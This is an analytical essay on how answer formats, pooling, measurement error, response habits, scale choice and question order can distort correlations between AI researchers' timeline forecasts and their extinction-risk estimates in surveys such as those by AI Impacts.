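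Part of the high correlation among timelines for truck drivers, surgeons and salespeople would exist even if every respondent judged each occupation separately. Some researchers probably do apply a general view of how fast AI is moving to every occupation, but an analyst could easily overestimate how much of the correlation this explains.

If a random half of a sample estimated two extinction risks in percent and the other half estimated both as "1 in X", a correlation of 0.30 between the estimates would rise to 0.88 under the assumptions used above. When only one of the two answers changed format, the same framing effect lowered a correlation from 0.40 to 0.16. Whether a framing effect raises or lowers a correlation therefore depends on which questions changed format together, not on the size of the effect.

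### Different wordings for different samples

Random assignment keeps the groups alike in everything except the wording, but separate surveys each have their own questions and respondents. The between-group covariance can then take either sign, even if the respondents in both surveys hold the same beliefs.

If two surveys of equal size reach people with identical views, pooling them can still create a correlation between timelines and risk that exists in neither survey. In this example, the first survey asks about HLMI and takes risk in percent, while the second asks about FAOL and takes risk as "1 in X". People in the first survey appear to expect advanced AI sooner and to fear it more, and the pooled correlation is 0.51. If the surveys swap risk formats, it becomes −0.51. If the correlation within each survey is 0.40 instead of zero, the pooled correlation is 0.65 with the original formats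 and −0.38 with the swapped ones. These examples use an extreme difference in format. If both surveys use the same format, but one pairs HLMI with loss of control and the other pairs FAOL with the broad extinction question, pooling unrelated answers produces a correlation of 0.07.

Published surveys differ in this way. Grace and colleagues compare their results with those of several other surveys. In 2019, authors at two machine-learning conferences gave a median probability of 2% to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome. In 2022, 36% of researchers in computational linguistics agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. In 2023, 17% of a group of computer science professors were somewhat or extremely pessimistic about where "we will land with AI in the end".

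To put these groups on one scale of worry, an analyst has to convert an agreement rate and a level of pessimism into something like a probability. Any error in the conversion shifts the worry estimates for a whole profession. If that profession also has unusually short or long timelines, the error shows up as a correlation between worry and timelines. Timelines are also hard to put on one scale, because some published forecasts are about artificial general intelligence and others are about AI that transforms the economy, which might not be general.

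Wording can also differ between samples within a single project. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports on the 2019 survey, which had a new sample and a panel sample. In the fixed-years format, the new sample gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 50 years. The panel gave them for 10, 20 and 40 years to match the 2016 question, which was sensible for tracking change since then. If respondents take hints from the years listed, part of any difference between the two samples could come from whether the list ended at 40 or 50 years.

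Calculating the correlation separately in each survey removes the between-group covariance, and so removes the false correlation that differences in wording create. It also removes the effect of any real difference between the populations, and researchers can't distinguish the two effects from the answers alone. To do that, they would have to give each wording to a random half of each population.

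### When a wording affects some people more than others

The arithmetic so far assumes that a wording shifts everyone's answers by the same amount. A wording that shifts some people's answers more than others' can distort a correlation even when every respondent saw the same question.

Grace and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that quantitative training may make AI researchers less susceptible to the "1 in X" effect. If so, the "1 in X" wording should shift less numerate people's answers more than other people's, and any sample that includes both will contain two hidden groups that respond differently to the wording.

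Suppose everyone answers in odds, and the less numerate half's risk estimates drop from around 2% to around 1 in 30 million, while the others answer as they would have in percent. If numeracy is unrelated to beliefs about AI, a correlation of 0.40 falls to 0.16, just as it did when half the sample saw a different format. Here, though, an analyst can't correct for this by separating the formats, because there is only one. Now suppose the less numerate half also expect AI half a standard deviation sooner. Short timelines then go with tiny risk estimates for a reason unrelated to anyone's view of the danger, and a correlation of 0.39 becomes −0.06.

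When surveys about AI timelines used the fixed-probabilities format, which asks for a number of years, some respondents answered "never" or "infinity". Grace and colleagues recorded these answers as 100 million years in the 2023 data and found that the exact figure made little difference to their analysis, but it would make a large difference to a correlation. On the log scale, 100 million years is about 15 standard deviations from the median of 20 years. If only 1% of respondents had that value and their risk estimates were average, a correlation of 0.40 would fall to 0.22. The fixed-years format produces no such outliers, because the lowest possible answer is 0%. The analyst can avoid the problem by ranking the answers from earliest to latest, with "never" as the latest.

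A change in wording can affect groups of respondents differently even if the average answer stays the same. In 2023, AI Impacts asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research and gave half of the respondents research on bias in AI models as an extra example. The averages were almost the same, so Grace and colleagues combined the 1,329 answers, which is fine for reporting an average. But the example could have raised support among people who care about bias and lowered it among people who care about extinction, with the two changes cancelling out. Comparing the correlation between support and beliefs about extinction risk in the two halves would test for this.

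### Correlating within each format

Calculating a correlation within each format and then averaging the results solves the problem of mixed formats. It also avoids the curve-fitting that pooling requires. Grace and colleagues use a gamma curve, which has only two adjustable parameters and so may not pass through all three points. The problem is worse for FAOL, because the median respondent given fixed years put the chance at only 10% within 50 years. For most of that group, the year at which the chance reaches 50% has to be extrapolated beyond the years they were asked about.

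Within a single format, the analyst can use the answers as people gave them. For fixed probabilities, the measure is the number of years until a 50% chance, with the sign reversed so that higher values mean sooner. The fixed-years measure is the probability by a set year, which needs no reversal because a higher probability already means sooner. Without the reversal, the two correlations would cancel out. Twenty years is a good choice for HLMI, where the 15th and 85th percentiles are 4% and 75%. For FAOL, half of the answers for 20 years are 2% or less, so 50 years gives more variation.

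Before averaging, statisticians usually transform each correlation r so that its sampling error depends only on the number of people n:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

They then weight each z by n − 3, take the average and convert it back to a correlation. Suppose the correlation between HLMI timelines and the broad extinction question is 0.36 among 415 people given fixed probabilities and 0.44 among 400 given fixed years. The z values are 0.377 and 0.472. They differ by 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be chance. Their weighted average is 0.424, which converts back to a correlation of 0.40, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.34 to 0.46. The interval is almost as narrow as if all 815 people had answered in one format. If the two correlations clearly differed, the analyst should report both, because an average would hide the effect of the format.

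The 2023 AI Impacts data allow this analysis for many pairs of questions. The numbers per format are estimates:

| Pair of questions | Effect of pooling formats | People per format |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI timeline and long-run impact | Shrinks the correlation | 815 to 850 |
| HLMI timeline and extinction, no time limit | Shrinks | 400 to 415 |
| HLMI timeline and either narrower extinction question | Shrinks | About 200 |
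| FAOL timeline and long-run impact | Shrinks | About 375 |
| FAOL timeline and extinction, no time limit | Shrinks | About 185 |
| FAOL timeline and either narrower extinction question | Shrinks | About 90 |
| FAOL timeline and one of the four set occupations | Inflates | About 385 |
| Timelines for two particular tasks | Inflates | About 10 |

Small groups are more useful when combined. For extinction within 100 years, an analyst can calculate four correlations, one for each combination of timeline definition and format, and average them over about 585 people if they are similar. Combining groups helps little with tasks, because ten people per format are too few to draw any conclusion about one pair, although an average over all the pairs of tasks would be more stable.

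AI Impacts asked different people about HLMI and FAOL, so no method can estimate the correlation between the two timelines. That correlation would be the most direct test of whether researchers who expect machines to master every task soon also expect every occupation to become automatable soon.

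## Random error, answering habits and the choice of scale

Even when everyone sees the same questions in the same format, people make random mistakes, use numbers differently and sometimes give extreme answers such as "never" or 0%. Random mistakes weaken the correlation between two answers. Habits that affect both answers can strengthen or reverse it, and a few extreme answers can outweigh all the others.

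### Why random error weakens correlations

Suppose each recorded answer is a belief plus a random error, and the errors are unrelated to the beliefs and to each other. On average they then leave the covariance between two answers unchanged. But they add to the variance of each answer (the square of its standard deviation). Reliability is the share of that variance that reflects stable differences between people:

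reliability = variance of beliefs ÷ variance of answers

Dividing the unchanged covariance by the two larger standard deviations gives

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

The psychologist Charles Spearman published this result in 1904, and statisticians call the effect attenuation. If the true correlation between timelines and risk is 0.6, and the reliability is 0.6 for timelines and 0.5 for risk estimates, the observed correlation is 0.6 × √(0.6 × 0.5), or 0.33. A larger sample makes the estimate of 0.33 more precise but doesn't bring it closer to 0.6.

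Attenuation can also make two groups look different when their beliefs have the same structure. If both questions have a reliability of 0.9 among specialists and 0.4 among other researchers, a true correlation of 0.6 in both groups appears as 0.54 among the specialists and 0.24 among the others. An analyst could easily conclude that short timelines and high risk go together mainly among specialists, even though the groups differ only in how consistently they answer.

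Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two questions' reliabilities recovers the true correlation, but only if the reliabilities are right. Someone who guessed a reliability of 0.3 for both questions would adjust an observed correlation of 0.33 to 1.1, which is impossible because a correlation can't exceed 1.

### How reliable AI forecasts are

Researchers can detect some errors from the answers themselves. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues discarded timeline answers from 206 of 2,752 respondents because the probabilities fell as the years went on, which is impossible for the chance that a milestone has happened by a given date. Other respondents wrote a calendar year such as 2033 when the question asked for a number of years, and the researchers corrected these answers. Such checks only catch answers that contradict themselves or look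 absurd, so they would miss a person who meant 40 years but typed 20.

To measure reliability, researchers need two answers from the same person to the same question. The 2019 survey in *Forecasting AI Progress* came closest to providing this for timelines. The team wrote to all 352 respondents from 2016, received 84 replies and could match 49 of them to the earlier answers. Among these 49, the combined forecast for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved from 2062 to 2076, but the change was not statistically significant.

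That result is about the group's forecast, but reliability depends on whether people kept their places relative to one another. If the people with the shortest and longest timelines had swapped answers, the group's forecast would have stayed the same, but reliability would have looked very poor. The correlation between each person's 2016 and 2019 answers would measure reliability, but it is missing. With 49 people, it would be imprecise anyway. An observed correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% confidence interval from 0.25 to 0.68.

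Three years is also long enough for people to change their minds. If reliability is the same both times,

correlation between two surveys = reliability × correlation between old and new beliefs

A correlation of 0.48 between answers in two surveys could mean a reliability of 0.6 and a correlation of 0.8 between old and new beliefs, or a reliability of 0.48 and no change in beliefs. Asking the same people the same question a third time can distinguish these cases, provided that beliefs drift step by step. Suppose the correlation is 0.48 between neighbouring surveys and 0.384 between the first and the last. The reliability is then the product of the two neighbouring correlations divided by the correlation between the first and last surveys, or 0.48 × 0.48 ÷ 0.384 = 0.6.

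For risk, the data already exist, since AI Impacts points out that everyone who completed the survey gave two estimates for outcomes similar to extinction, one in the question about long-run impact and one in an extinction question. The published results compare only totals. In 2023, 38% of respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 10% chance, and 47% of those who got the broad extinction question answered at least 10%.

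These percentages show very little about how consistently individuals answered the two questions. Given the totals, anywhere from 9% to 85% of people could have answers on different sides of the 10% line, depending on how consistent they were. Anyone can measure this consistency by correlating the two answers in the published data, which include about 1,300 people for the broad question alone.

The result would still be only a rough measure of reliability. People answer both questions within minutes of each other, so their mood and their memory of the earlier answer make them look more consistent than they would a month later. But a person may also have good reasons to give two different numbers, because the questions differ in meaning. The one about long-run impact assumes that HLMI will exist, and its "extremely bad" category could include disasters short of extinction.

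### A precedent from political science

Researchers who study voters have argued for decades about whether weakly correlated answers show weakly connected opinions. In his 1964 essay *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, Philip Converse reported that Americans' opinions on one political issue barely predicted their opinions on another, and that many people changed sides from one interview to the next. Candidates for Congress had much more closely connected opinions. Converse concluded that much of the public had no real opinion on many of the issues interviewers asked about.

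Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, blamed the survey questions instead. They averaged many questions on one broad subject, such as government involvement in the economy, and found that voters' preferences then looked well structured and stable. They reported that stability rose steadily as they added questions and could approach that of party identification, one of the most stable things political scientists measure. The averages also explained presidential votes much better than single questions did.

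Averaging works because independent errors partly cancel out. If one question has reliability r, the average of k equally good questions has

reliability of the average = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The table is an illustration with a reliability of 0.4 per question and a true correlation of 0.6 between two beliefs.

| Questions per belief | Reliability of the average | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|
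| 1 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.52 |

The same people would seem to hold the loosely connected opinions that Converse described if a survey asked one question per belief, and a fairly coherent outlook if it asked ten.

Ansolabehere's *Using Multiple Measures to Gauge and Reduce Survey Error* lists vague concepts, confusing wording and inattentive respondents as sources of error. Questions about machines that surpass people at every task, or about "severe disempowerment", are probably no easier to answer than questions about taxes. But AI surveys offer few questions to average to reduce such error. In the AI Impacts data, an analyst can combine each person's two risk answers, which would raise reliability from 0.5 to 0.67 and the observed correlation in the first illustration from 0.33 to 0.38. For timelines, most people forecast either HLMI or full automation of labor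 (FAOL), but not both. The three points they give come from a single train of thought, so their errors are unlikely to be independent.

Attenuation can't explain every missing correlation. One test comes from the 2019 survey, whose researchers checked whether people's overall outlook on HLMI, scored from +2 for extremely good to −2 for extremely bad, predicted their timelines, and found that it didn't. With other characteristics held constant, a one-point better outlook was associated with a timeline about 3% shorter, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% shorter to 24% longer.

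That result converts to a correlation of about −0.01 between short timelines and a gloomy outlook, with an interval from roughly −0.13 to 0.11. Correcting for reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 gives a wider interval, from −0.24 to 0.19. Random error of that size therefore couldn't have hidden a strong relationship among these 289 researchers.

This doesn't rule out a link between timelines and extinction risk, because the outlook score averages over good and bad outcomes. A person who expects either a very good outcome or extinction can score near zero, and in 2023 nearly two thirds of the AI Impacts respondents gave some probability to both extremes. The calculation also controlled for familiarity with AI safety, which may partly explain why the two beliefs go together.

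### Answering habits

Random error differs from one answer to the next, but a response style affects many of a person's answers. Let two beliefs each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of ρ. Add a habit with variance h that shifts both answers by the same amount, and independent random errors with variance e:

observed correlation = (ρ + h) ÷ (1 + h + e)

If the beliefs are unrelated, the habit has a variance of 0.3 and there is no random error, the answers correlate at 0.3 ÷ 1.3 = 0.23. This correlation comes entirely from some people tending to answer high on both questions and others tending to answer low.

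Averaging many questions doesn't remove the effect of such a habit. With an error variance of 1 per question, the false correlation is 0.13 for single questions and 0.21 for averages of ten, because averaging reduces the random error that had been weakening the correlation. A structure that becomes clearer as researchers add questions may therefore reflect beliefs, answering habits or both.

The best-known habit is agreeing, which matters most in questionnaires made of statements, such as Field's survey of AI experts. A person who agrees with almost everything would accept both "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about" and a statement that AI could cause a catastrophe. These express opposite attitudes, so once the analyst reverses the scale of one, the habit lowers the correlation, and two unrelated beliefs would correlate at −0.23. When both statements express worry, the habit raises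 the correlation. Including some statements that express worry and some that dismiss it lets the analyst see how much people agree with everything.

Forecasting questions contain no statements to agree with, but some people may habitually write higher numbers than others. Such a person would give a high risk estimate whichever timeline format they were given, but would appear to have a short timeline when answering in probabilities and a long one when answering in years. With a true correlation of 0.40 between high risk estimates and short timelines, a habit variance of 0.3 and no random error, the observed correlation would be 0.54 in the half of the sample that gives probabilities for fixed years and 0.08 in the half that gives years.

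The AI Impacts data allow this comparison. With about 400 people per format for the broad extinction question, a gap between 0.54 and 0.08 would be easy to see. If the two correlations were close, that would be good evidence against a strong habit of writing high numbers. It would not rule out a habit confined to percentages, which would inflate the fixed-years correlation but only add noise to the other correlation.

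Extreme answers are common in these surveys. In the 2019 survey, 11% of respondents gave a combined 100% to the two good outcomes of HLMI. Grace and colleagues saw so many answers of 0% and 100% to a question on the causes of AI progress that they suspected a misunderstanding. A habit of giving extreme answers moves people who lean towards yes up to 100% and people who lean towards no down to 0%. It creates a correlation between answers to two questions when typical answers to both are low, as they are for extinction and for FAOL within 20 years, because people with the habit answer 0% to both and look like confident sceptics.

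People who write 50% to mean "I don't know" have a similar effect in the opposite direction. On those two questions, 50% is far above the typical answer, so a respondent without an opinion looks like someone who expects full automation soon and fears extinction.

Rounding does less harm when answers are analysed as percentages than when they are analysed as ratios or log-odds. Rounding to the nearest 10% adds an error with a standard deviation of only about 3 percentage points. But a person who thinks the risk is 1 in 10,000 and enters 1% has raised the estimate a hundredfold.

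### How large the effect of habits is

Psychologists disagree about how much shared habits and shared methods distort survey research in general. A widely cited 2003 review by Philip Podsakoff and co-authors, *Common Method Biases in Behavioral Research*, treated the problem as serious. It cited an earlier estimate that about a quarter of the variance in a typical measure comes from systematic error of this kind, close to the 23% in the illustration above. Paul Spector replied in 2006 with *Method Variance in Organizational Research: Truth or Urban Legend?* He argued that if using one questionnaire inflated every correlation, unrelated questions in the same questionnaire would always correlate, and they often don't.

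The 2019 AI survey is a case of the sort Spector had in mind. Each respondent forecast HLMI and three nearer milestones, such as an AI writing a bestselling novel. If some people habitually named distant dates or low probabilities, their forecasts for HLMI and the milestones should have been correlated. The researchers found no statistically significant correlation. In a sample of this size, a correlation of 0.23 would be about four standard errors from zero, though random error could have shrunk it and made it harder to detect.

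The null result is also surprising because a real general view of how fast AI is moving should have produced a correlation too. The result suggests that AI researchers have at most a weak habit of giving early or late dates. It is not evidence about habits in giving percentages for extinction, where people have less information and may rely more on habit.

An answering habit can also offset the effect of random error on a correlation. With a true correlation of 0.40, a habit variance of 0.3 and an error variance of 0.5, the observed correlation is 0.7 ÷ 1.8 = 0.39. Correcting only for random error would then overstate the true correlation, and removing only the habit would understate it.

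### Raw numbers, logarithms or ranks

The analyst also has to decide what counts as a large difference between two answers. Here are six invented respondents:

| Years until a 50% chance of HLMI | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction | 50% | 20% | 10% | 5% | 1% | 5% |

Apart from the last person, the shorter a person's timeline, the higher the risk they give. But the correlation can range from weak to perfect, depending on the scale and on how the analyst treats "never". In the middle column below, timelines are logarithms of years and risks are log-odds. All timelines are reverse-scored.

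| Treatment of "never" | Raw values | Logarithms and log-odds | Ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000,000 years | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.90 |
| Same as the largest other answer (80 years) | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Left out | 0.72 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The 0.27 has little to do with timelines, because waits of 5 and 80 years are practically the same next to 100 million years. The calculation only compares the last person's 5% risk with the other five people's average of 17%. Taking logarithms shrinks the gap between "never" and the other answers but still leaves it very large. Ranking the answers puts "never" one place after 80 years, and that order is all the respondent told us.

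AI Impacts coded "never" as 100,000,000 years only in 2023. In 2022 it used the largest answer anyone else gave. An analyst who used raw values or logarithms for both rounds could therefore find that the correlation had fallen sharply even if nobody had changed their mind.

The averages that Adamczewski tabulates indicate that very few people answered "never". Among the 875 people asked about HLMI in the fixed-probabilities format, the mean answer for a 90% chance was 457,000 years, which is what four answers of "never" would produce. For a 50% chance, the mean was 1,310 years. A single "never" would have pushed it above 100,000, so nobody can have given that answer, although some must have named very distant dates. For a 50% chance of FAOL, the mean of 784,000 years implies about three answers of "never" among some 385 people. On a raw scale, those few people would largely determine the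 correlation.

Risk estimates have the same problem at the other end, because the log-odds of 0% are minus infinity. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, examined 163 forecasts of extinction caused by AI by 2100 from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Seven were exactly zero, six of them from superforecasters. Grilo considered the zeros nonsensical, supposed that the forecasters meant an astronomically low risk, and left them out of the averages. But leaving the zeros out of a correlation would remove some of the least worried people in the sample, nearly all of them superforecasters.

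An analyst who replaces the zeros has to invent a number, and the choice affects the correlation. Suppose 4% of a sample answer zero and have average timelines. Among the others, timelines and the log-odds of risk have a correlation of 0.40, and the typical risk estimate is 1%, with a standard deviation of 3 in log-odds. If the analyst replaces each zero with 1 in a million, the overall correlation is 0.33. With 1 in a quadrillion, it is 0.18.

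The effect is reversed for the correlation between two risk questions. If the same 4% of respondents answer zero to both and everyone else's estimates are unrelated, the correlation is 0.27 with the milder replacement for zero and 0.80 with the more extreme one. An analyst could conclude that a general pessimism connects fears of AI and fears of nuclear war, when the correlation comes from a few people who write zero to mean "negligible".

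The nonzero forecasts also vary enormously. Grilo converted them to risks per year and found that the 95th percentile was 489,000 times the 5th, compared with 5,760 times for nuclear extinction. Over the period to 2100, the 95th and 5th percentiles for AI correspond to risks of about 37% and 1 in a million. The highest forecast was about 92%, and the lowest nonzero one was about 1 in 100 billion.

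With a spread like that, the choice of scale affects which disagreements have the most influence on a correlation. Suppose three forecasters say 1 in a million, 1% and 50%. In percentage points, the gap between the second and third is 49 times the gap between the first and second, but in log-odds it is half as large. A correlation in raw percentages therefore mostly reflects differences among worried people. Using log-odds gives great weight to differences among sceptics, even when they are only giving different numbers for "practically zero".

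Averages also depend on the scale, though less. For AI extinction, Grilo's mean was 0.12% a year and the geometric mean, which works with ratios, was 0.0055%, a factor of 22. Forecasters differed by a factor of 489,000, so the choice of forecaster matters far more than the choice of average.

Ranks are the safest starting point for testing whether shorter timelines go with higher risk estimates. They don't require replacing answers of 0% with an invented number, and they are the same for percentages and log-odds. But they ignore distance, so moving from 5% to 6% can change a person's rank more than moving from 50% to 90% if more people's answers fall between 5% and 6%. Ranking also can't undo rounding, which leaves many people tied at 5% or 10%. If log-odds and ranks give clearly different correlations, a few extreme answers are probably the reason, and trying several replacements for zero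 will show how much the result depends on those answers.

### Curves, averages and apparent camps

Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 answers to test how much the forecast depends on the type of curve fitted to each person's three points. The gamma curves that Grace and colleagues fitted were sometimes badly wrong for individuals. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, multiplying the odds by 777. However, replacing the gamma curves with ones that pass through all three points hardly changed the combined forecast.

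That reassurance applies to averages, where errors in individual curves can cancel out. In a correlation, they act as random error and weaken the result. In the worst cases, the curve missed the 10% or 90% point but never the 50% point, so the year of a 50% chance is a fairly safe measure for people who gave it directly.

The method of averaging made a bigger difference than the curves. The median forecast gives lower probabilities than the mean for early years and higher ones for late years, so it looks more confident. Adamczewski has very little confidence that the median is the better choice.

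Averaging in log-odds was unworkable because, for nearly every year, many respondents' curves were so close to 0 or 1 that they pulled the average to that extreme. Adamczewski tried limiting extreme probabilities, but the result depended heavily on where he set the limits. The ordinary mean roughly matched the log-odds average with probabilities below 10% raised to 10% and those above 90% lowered to 90%.

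The reanalysis also showed that the respondents' probabilities for FAOL by 2080 or 2100 form one big group near 0 and another near 1, which Adamczewski describes as extreme polarisation. He found no such split for HLMI.

A scale of probabilities can produce two groups from opinions that have no gap in them. Suppose people are asked when an event will have a 50% chance of having happened, and their dates are spread evenly from 2040 to 2160. Suppose also that each person's probability rises from 10% to 90% over the 20 years centred on their date. About 42% of them would then give a probability below 10% that the event happens by 2100, another 42% would give one above 90%, and only 17% would be in between. Two groups appear whenever people disagree with each other by much more than each of them is unsure.

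The survey answers fit this explanation. In the fixed-probabilities format, the median answers for FAOL run from 40 years for a 10% chance to 100 years for a 90% chance, a factor of 2.5. The 15th and 85th percentiles of the answers for a 50% chance are 20 and 200 years, a factor of ten. For HLMI, the median answers run from 5 to 50 years, a factor of ten, and the percentiles are 7 and 50 years, a factor of about seven. Individual uncertainty about HLMI is therefore about as large as the disagreement between respondents, so their probabilities fill the middle of the scale.

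The answer format probably adds to the split over FAOL. Many of the fixed-years forecasts, which are the later ones, are still near the bottom of the scale for 2100, while many of the fixed-probabilities forecasts are near the top. An analyst looking for camps should therefore examine the dates within one format before drawing conclusions from the probabilities.

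## How the order of questions changes answers and correlations

An earlier question in a survey can change how people answer a later one. Survey researchers usually look for such effects in the average answers. The correlation between the answers matters more for the package account, and it can change a great deal even when both averages stay the same.

### How one question affects the next

Suppose a researcher taking a survey first forecasts that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive in ten years and then estimates the risk of extinction. To make the forecast, she recalls how fast AI has improved lately. That information is still fresh in her mind when she reaches the risk question, so it influences her answer more than it would have if the risk question had come first. Psychologists say the first question has made the information more accessible.

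The first answer can also act as an anchor, a number that pulls later estimates towards it even if it is irrelevant to them. People also like their answers to be consistent, and what seems consistent depends on what they have heard. A respondent who knows the package account may therefore raise her risk estimate because she has just given a short timeline, in which case her belief in the account produces evidence for it.

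An earlier question can also make the answers to two questions less similar. If a friend asks "How is your wife?" and then "And how is your family?", your second answer will probably be about your children, because you have already talked about your wife. The philosopher Paul Grice described how people in conversation try to be informative and avoid repeating themselves. For the same reason, respondents who have just answered a question about extinction may leave it out when they answer a later question about AI's dangers in general.

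### The average and the correlation

Let timeline scores and risk estimates both be in standard deviations from their averages, with a correlation of ρ. Suppose that answering the timeline question first adds w times the timeline score to each person's risk answer. Then

new correlation = (ρ + w) ÷ √(1 + w² + 2wρ)

For example, if ρ = 0.3 and w = 0.25, the correlation rises to 0.50, but the average risk estimate doesn't change, because people with short timelines raise their answers and people with long timelines lower theirs by the same total. An opening question about AI accidents could instead raise the average and leave the correlation at 0.3, if it added the same amount to everyone's risk estimate.

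Anchoring on one's own previous number can raise or lower the correlation between expecting AI soon and rating its risk as high, depending on the answer format. Suppose people shift their risk answer a fifth of the way towards the number they have just written, again measured in standard deviations. In the fixed-years format, a high number means that AI will come soon, and a correlation of 0.3 becomes 0.50. In the fixed-probabilities format, a high number means that AI will come late, and 0.3 becomes 0.05. A habit of writing high numbers would produce nearly the same results. A researcher could distinguish the two by putting unrelated questions in between, which should weaken the anchoring but not the habit.

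### Dating, marriage and happiness

In the 1980s, surveys of married Americans gave conflicting results on how a question about marriage affects answers to a later question about general happiness. In one, people called themselves happier after a question about their marriage than after one about their finances. In another, 52% said they were "very happy" when the general question came first, but only 38% did when it came after the marriage question, even though about two thirds called their marriage very happy.

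Strack, Martin and Schwarz (1987), in *The Context Paradox in Attitude Surveys*, tried to explain both results with one experiment. They gave 180 University of Illinois students a 15-item questionnaire, in which two items asked how happy they were with their dating and with life in general. A third answered the general question first. Another third answered the dating question first, at the bottom of one page, and the general question at the top of the next. The rest also answered the dating question first, but after an introduction saying that the researchers wanted to learn about two areas of life, dating and life in general.

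Students might simply have ticked the same number twice, because both answers were on the same 11-point scale. So in a second experiment, another 180 students wrote down how many dates they went on in a month.

| Correlation of general happiness with | General question first | Dating question first | Dating first, with joint introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness with dating | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
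| Number of dates a month | −0.12 | 0.66 | 0.15 |

The averages did not differ significantly between the groups in either experiment. A researcher would have concluded from the second order alone that dating matters a great deal to students' happiness, and from the first alone that it hardly matters. *Priming and communication*, the 1988 journal article that reported both experiments, argues that the dating question made students think of their love lives when they judged life in general, unless the introduction tied the two questions together and led them to leave dating out of the second answer.

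A third, much smaller experiment at the University of Mannheim is relevant to surveys that ask about one risk in two ways. Forty students rated how happy and how satisfied they were with their lives. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.91 when the questions had no introduction and 0.59 when they were introduced as being about two aspects of well-being. Respondents who see two questions about extinction side by side may likewise look for a difference between them. The correlation between their answers would then understate how reliable each answer is.

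Schwarz, Strack and Hans-Peter Mai reported a similar result for marriage in 1991. The correlation between satisfaction with marriage and satisfaction with life was 0.32 when the life question came first and 0.67 when the marriage question did. In *Reports of Subjective Well-Being*, Schwarz and Strack (1999) drew the sweeping conclusion from such research that people have no stable inner level of well-being to report, so they form a judgment on the spot from whatever comes to mind.

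### Smaller effects in later studies

The correlations in the dating experiments were imprecise because each group had only 60 students. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.16 runs from about −0.10 to 0.40, and the interval for the correlation of 0.55 runs from about 0.34 to 0.71. The difference between the two correlations is statistically significant, but the true difference could be much smaller or larger than the observed one.

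In a 2005 meta-analysis, Ulrich Schimmack and Shigehiro Oishi found that other researchers had mostly obtained much weaker effects. Schimmack later reanalysed the data in *Thinking Too Fast About Life-Satisfaction Judgments*, a post on his blog Replication Index. Small studies reach statistical significance only when they happen to find a large effect, so if journals prefer significant results, the published effects will be larger in smaller studies. Schimmack fitted a line through the published effects and extended it to estimate what a study with no sampling error would find. The slope was clear evidence that journals had preferred significant results. The corrected effect was close to zero and not statistically significant (p = 0.088), and the three results from Strack and Schwarz were far above the others.

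Schimmack is a party to this dispute, and small studies can find larger effects for legitimate reasons, such as closer control over how people fill in the questionnaire. Stronger evidence comes from a direct replication in *Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018), which repeated 28 psychology experiments, including the one on marriage, with thousands of people each. FORRT's *Assimilation and Contrast Effects in Part-Whole Question Sequences*, an entry in a database of replications, reports the result as a difference between z values, the transformed correlations used earlier for averaging across formats. The difference was 0.48 in the original study and −0.07 in the replication, which had over 7,000 people (95% confidence interval −0.12 to −0.02). The replication's difference is in the opposite direction from the original's and is roughly the size of the difference between correlations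 of 0.45 and 0.39.

So it isn't safe to assume that reversing two questions typically turns a weak correlation into a strong one. But the replication doesn't show that order is harmless for every kind of question. Most adults already have an opinion of their own life, whereas many AI researchers have barely thought about when machines will outdo people at everything, or what would follow, so they are more likely to form an answer on the spot. Schwarz and Strack's theory is most likely to hold for questions like these.

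Order effects may also differ between populations. In *Life Satisfaction Judgments and Item-Order Effects Across Cultures*, Saeki, Oishi and colleagues asked Americans and Japanese about parts of their lives either before or after asking about life in general. When judging life in general, the Americans gave more weight than the Japanese to the parts they were happiest with, especially when they had rated the parts first. An AI survey with respondents from several continents could therefore find a stronger correlation in one region because people there react more to the order of the questions.

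A question's position can matter even when the content of the earlier questions doesn't. *Effect of Item Order on Certain Psychometric Properties*, a paper on a questionnaire about private internet use at work, describes a study of personality tests in which each item appeared in every possible position. The average scores stayed the same, but later items were more reliable, perhaps because people had warmed to the subject. More reliable items attenuate correlations less. For example, if the true correlation between timelines and risk estimates is 0.6 and the reliability of timelines is 0.6, raising the reliability of risk estimates from 0.5 to 0.6 would lift the observed correlation from 0.33 to 0.36. Most AI surveys couldn't detect a difference that small.

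### Arguments and counterarguments

AI Impacts' informal polls of Americans provide some direct evidence that context changes risk estimates. Respondents gave their probability of extinction or disempowerment before and after reading one of eleven arguments. In the first poll, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their probability, 7 raised it and 12 kept it, even though many of those who lowered it called the argument fairly compelling.

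Grace and Young removed the counterarguments in two later polls, and probabilities rose overall. In the largest poll, with 500 people, 20% raised their answer, 15% lowered it and 65% gave the same one. The average rose by only about 1.3%.

The fall in the first poll was probably real. If people who changed their answer were equally likely to go up or down, a split at least as uneven as 21 to 7 would occur about once in 80 polls. The rise in the largest poll is less certain, since a split at least as uneven as 100 to 75 would occur about 7 times in 100. Grace and Young think the counterarguments caused the reversal, which is plausible, but they compared separate polls rather than randomly choosing who saw counterarguments within one poll.

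One of the eleven arguments was a control. It was headed as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but the text was only an argument that AI might contribute a lot to making music. It ranked third from the bottom at raising probabilities and third from the top at seeming compelling. Grace calls this a blow to the idea that the public finds real arguments more compelling than random noise. But the largest poll had about 45 people per argument, of whom only around nine would have raised their answer and seven lowered it, so a few people could change the ranking. The control better supports the more modest conclusion that many people change their answer when asked for a probability twice within minutes, whatever they read in between.

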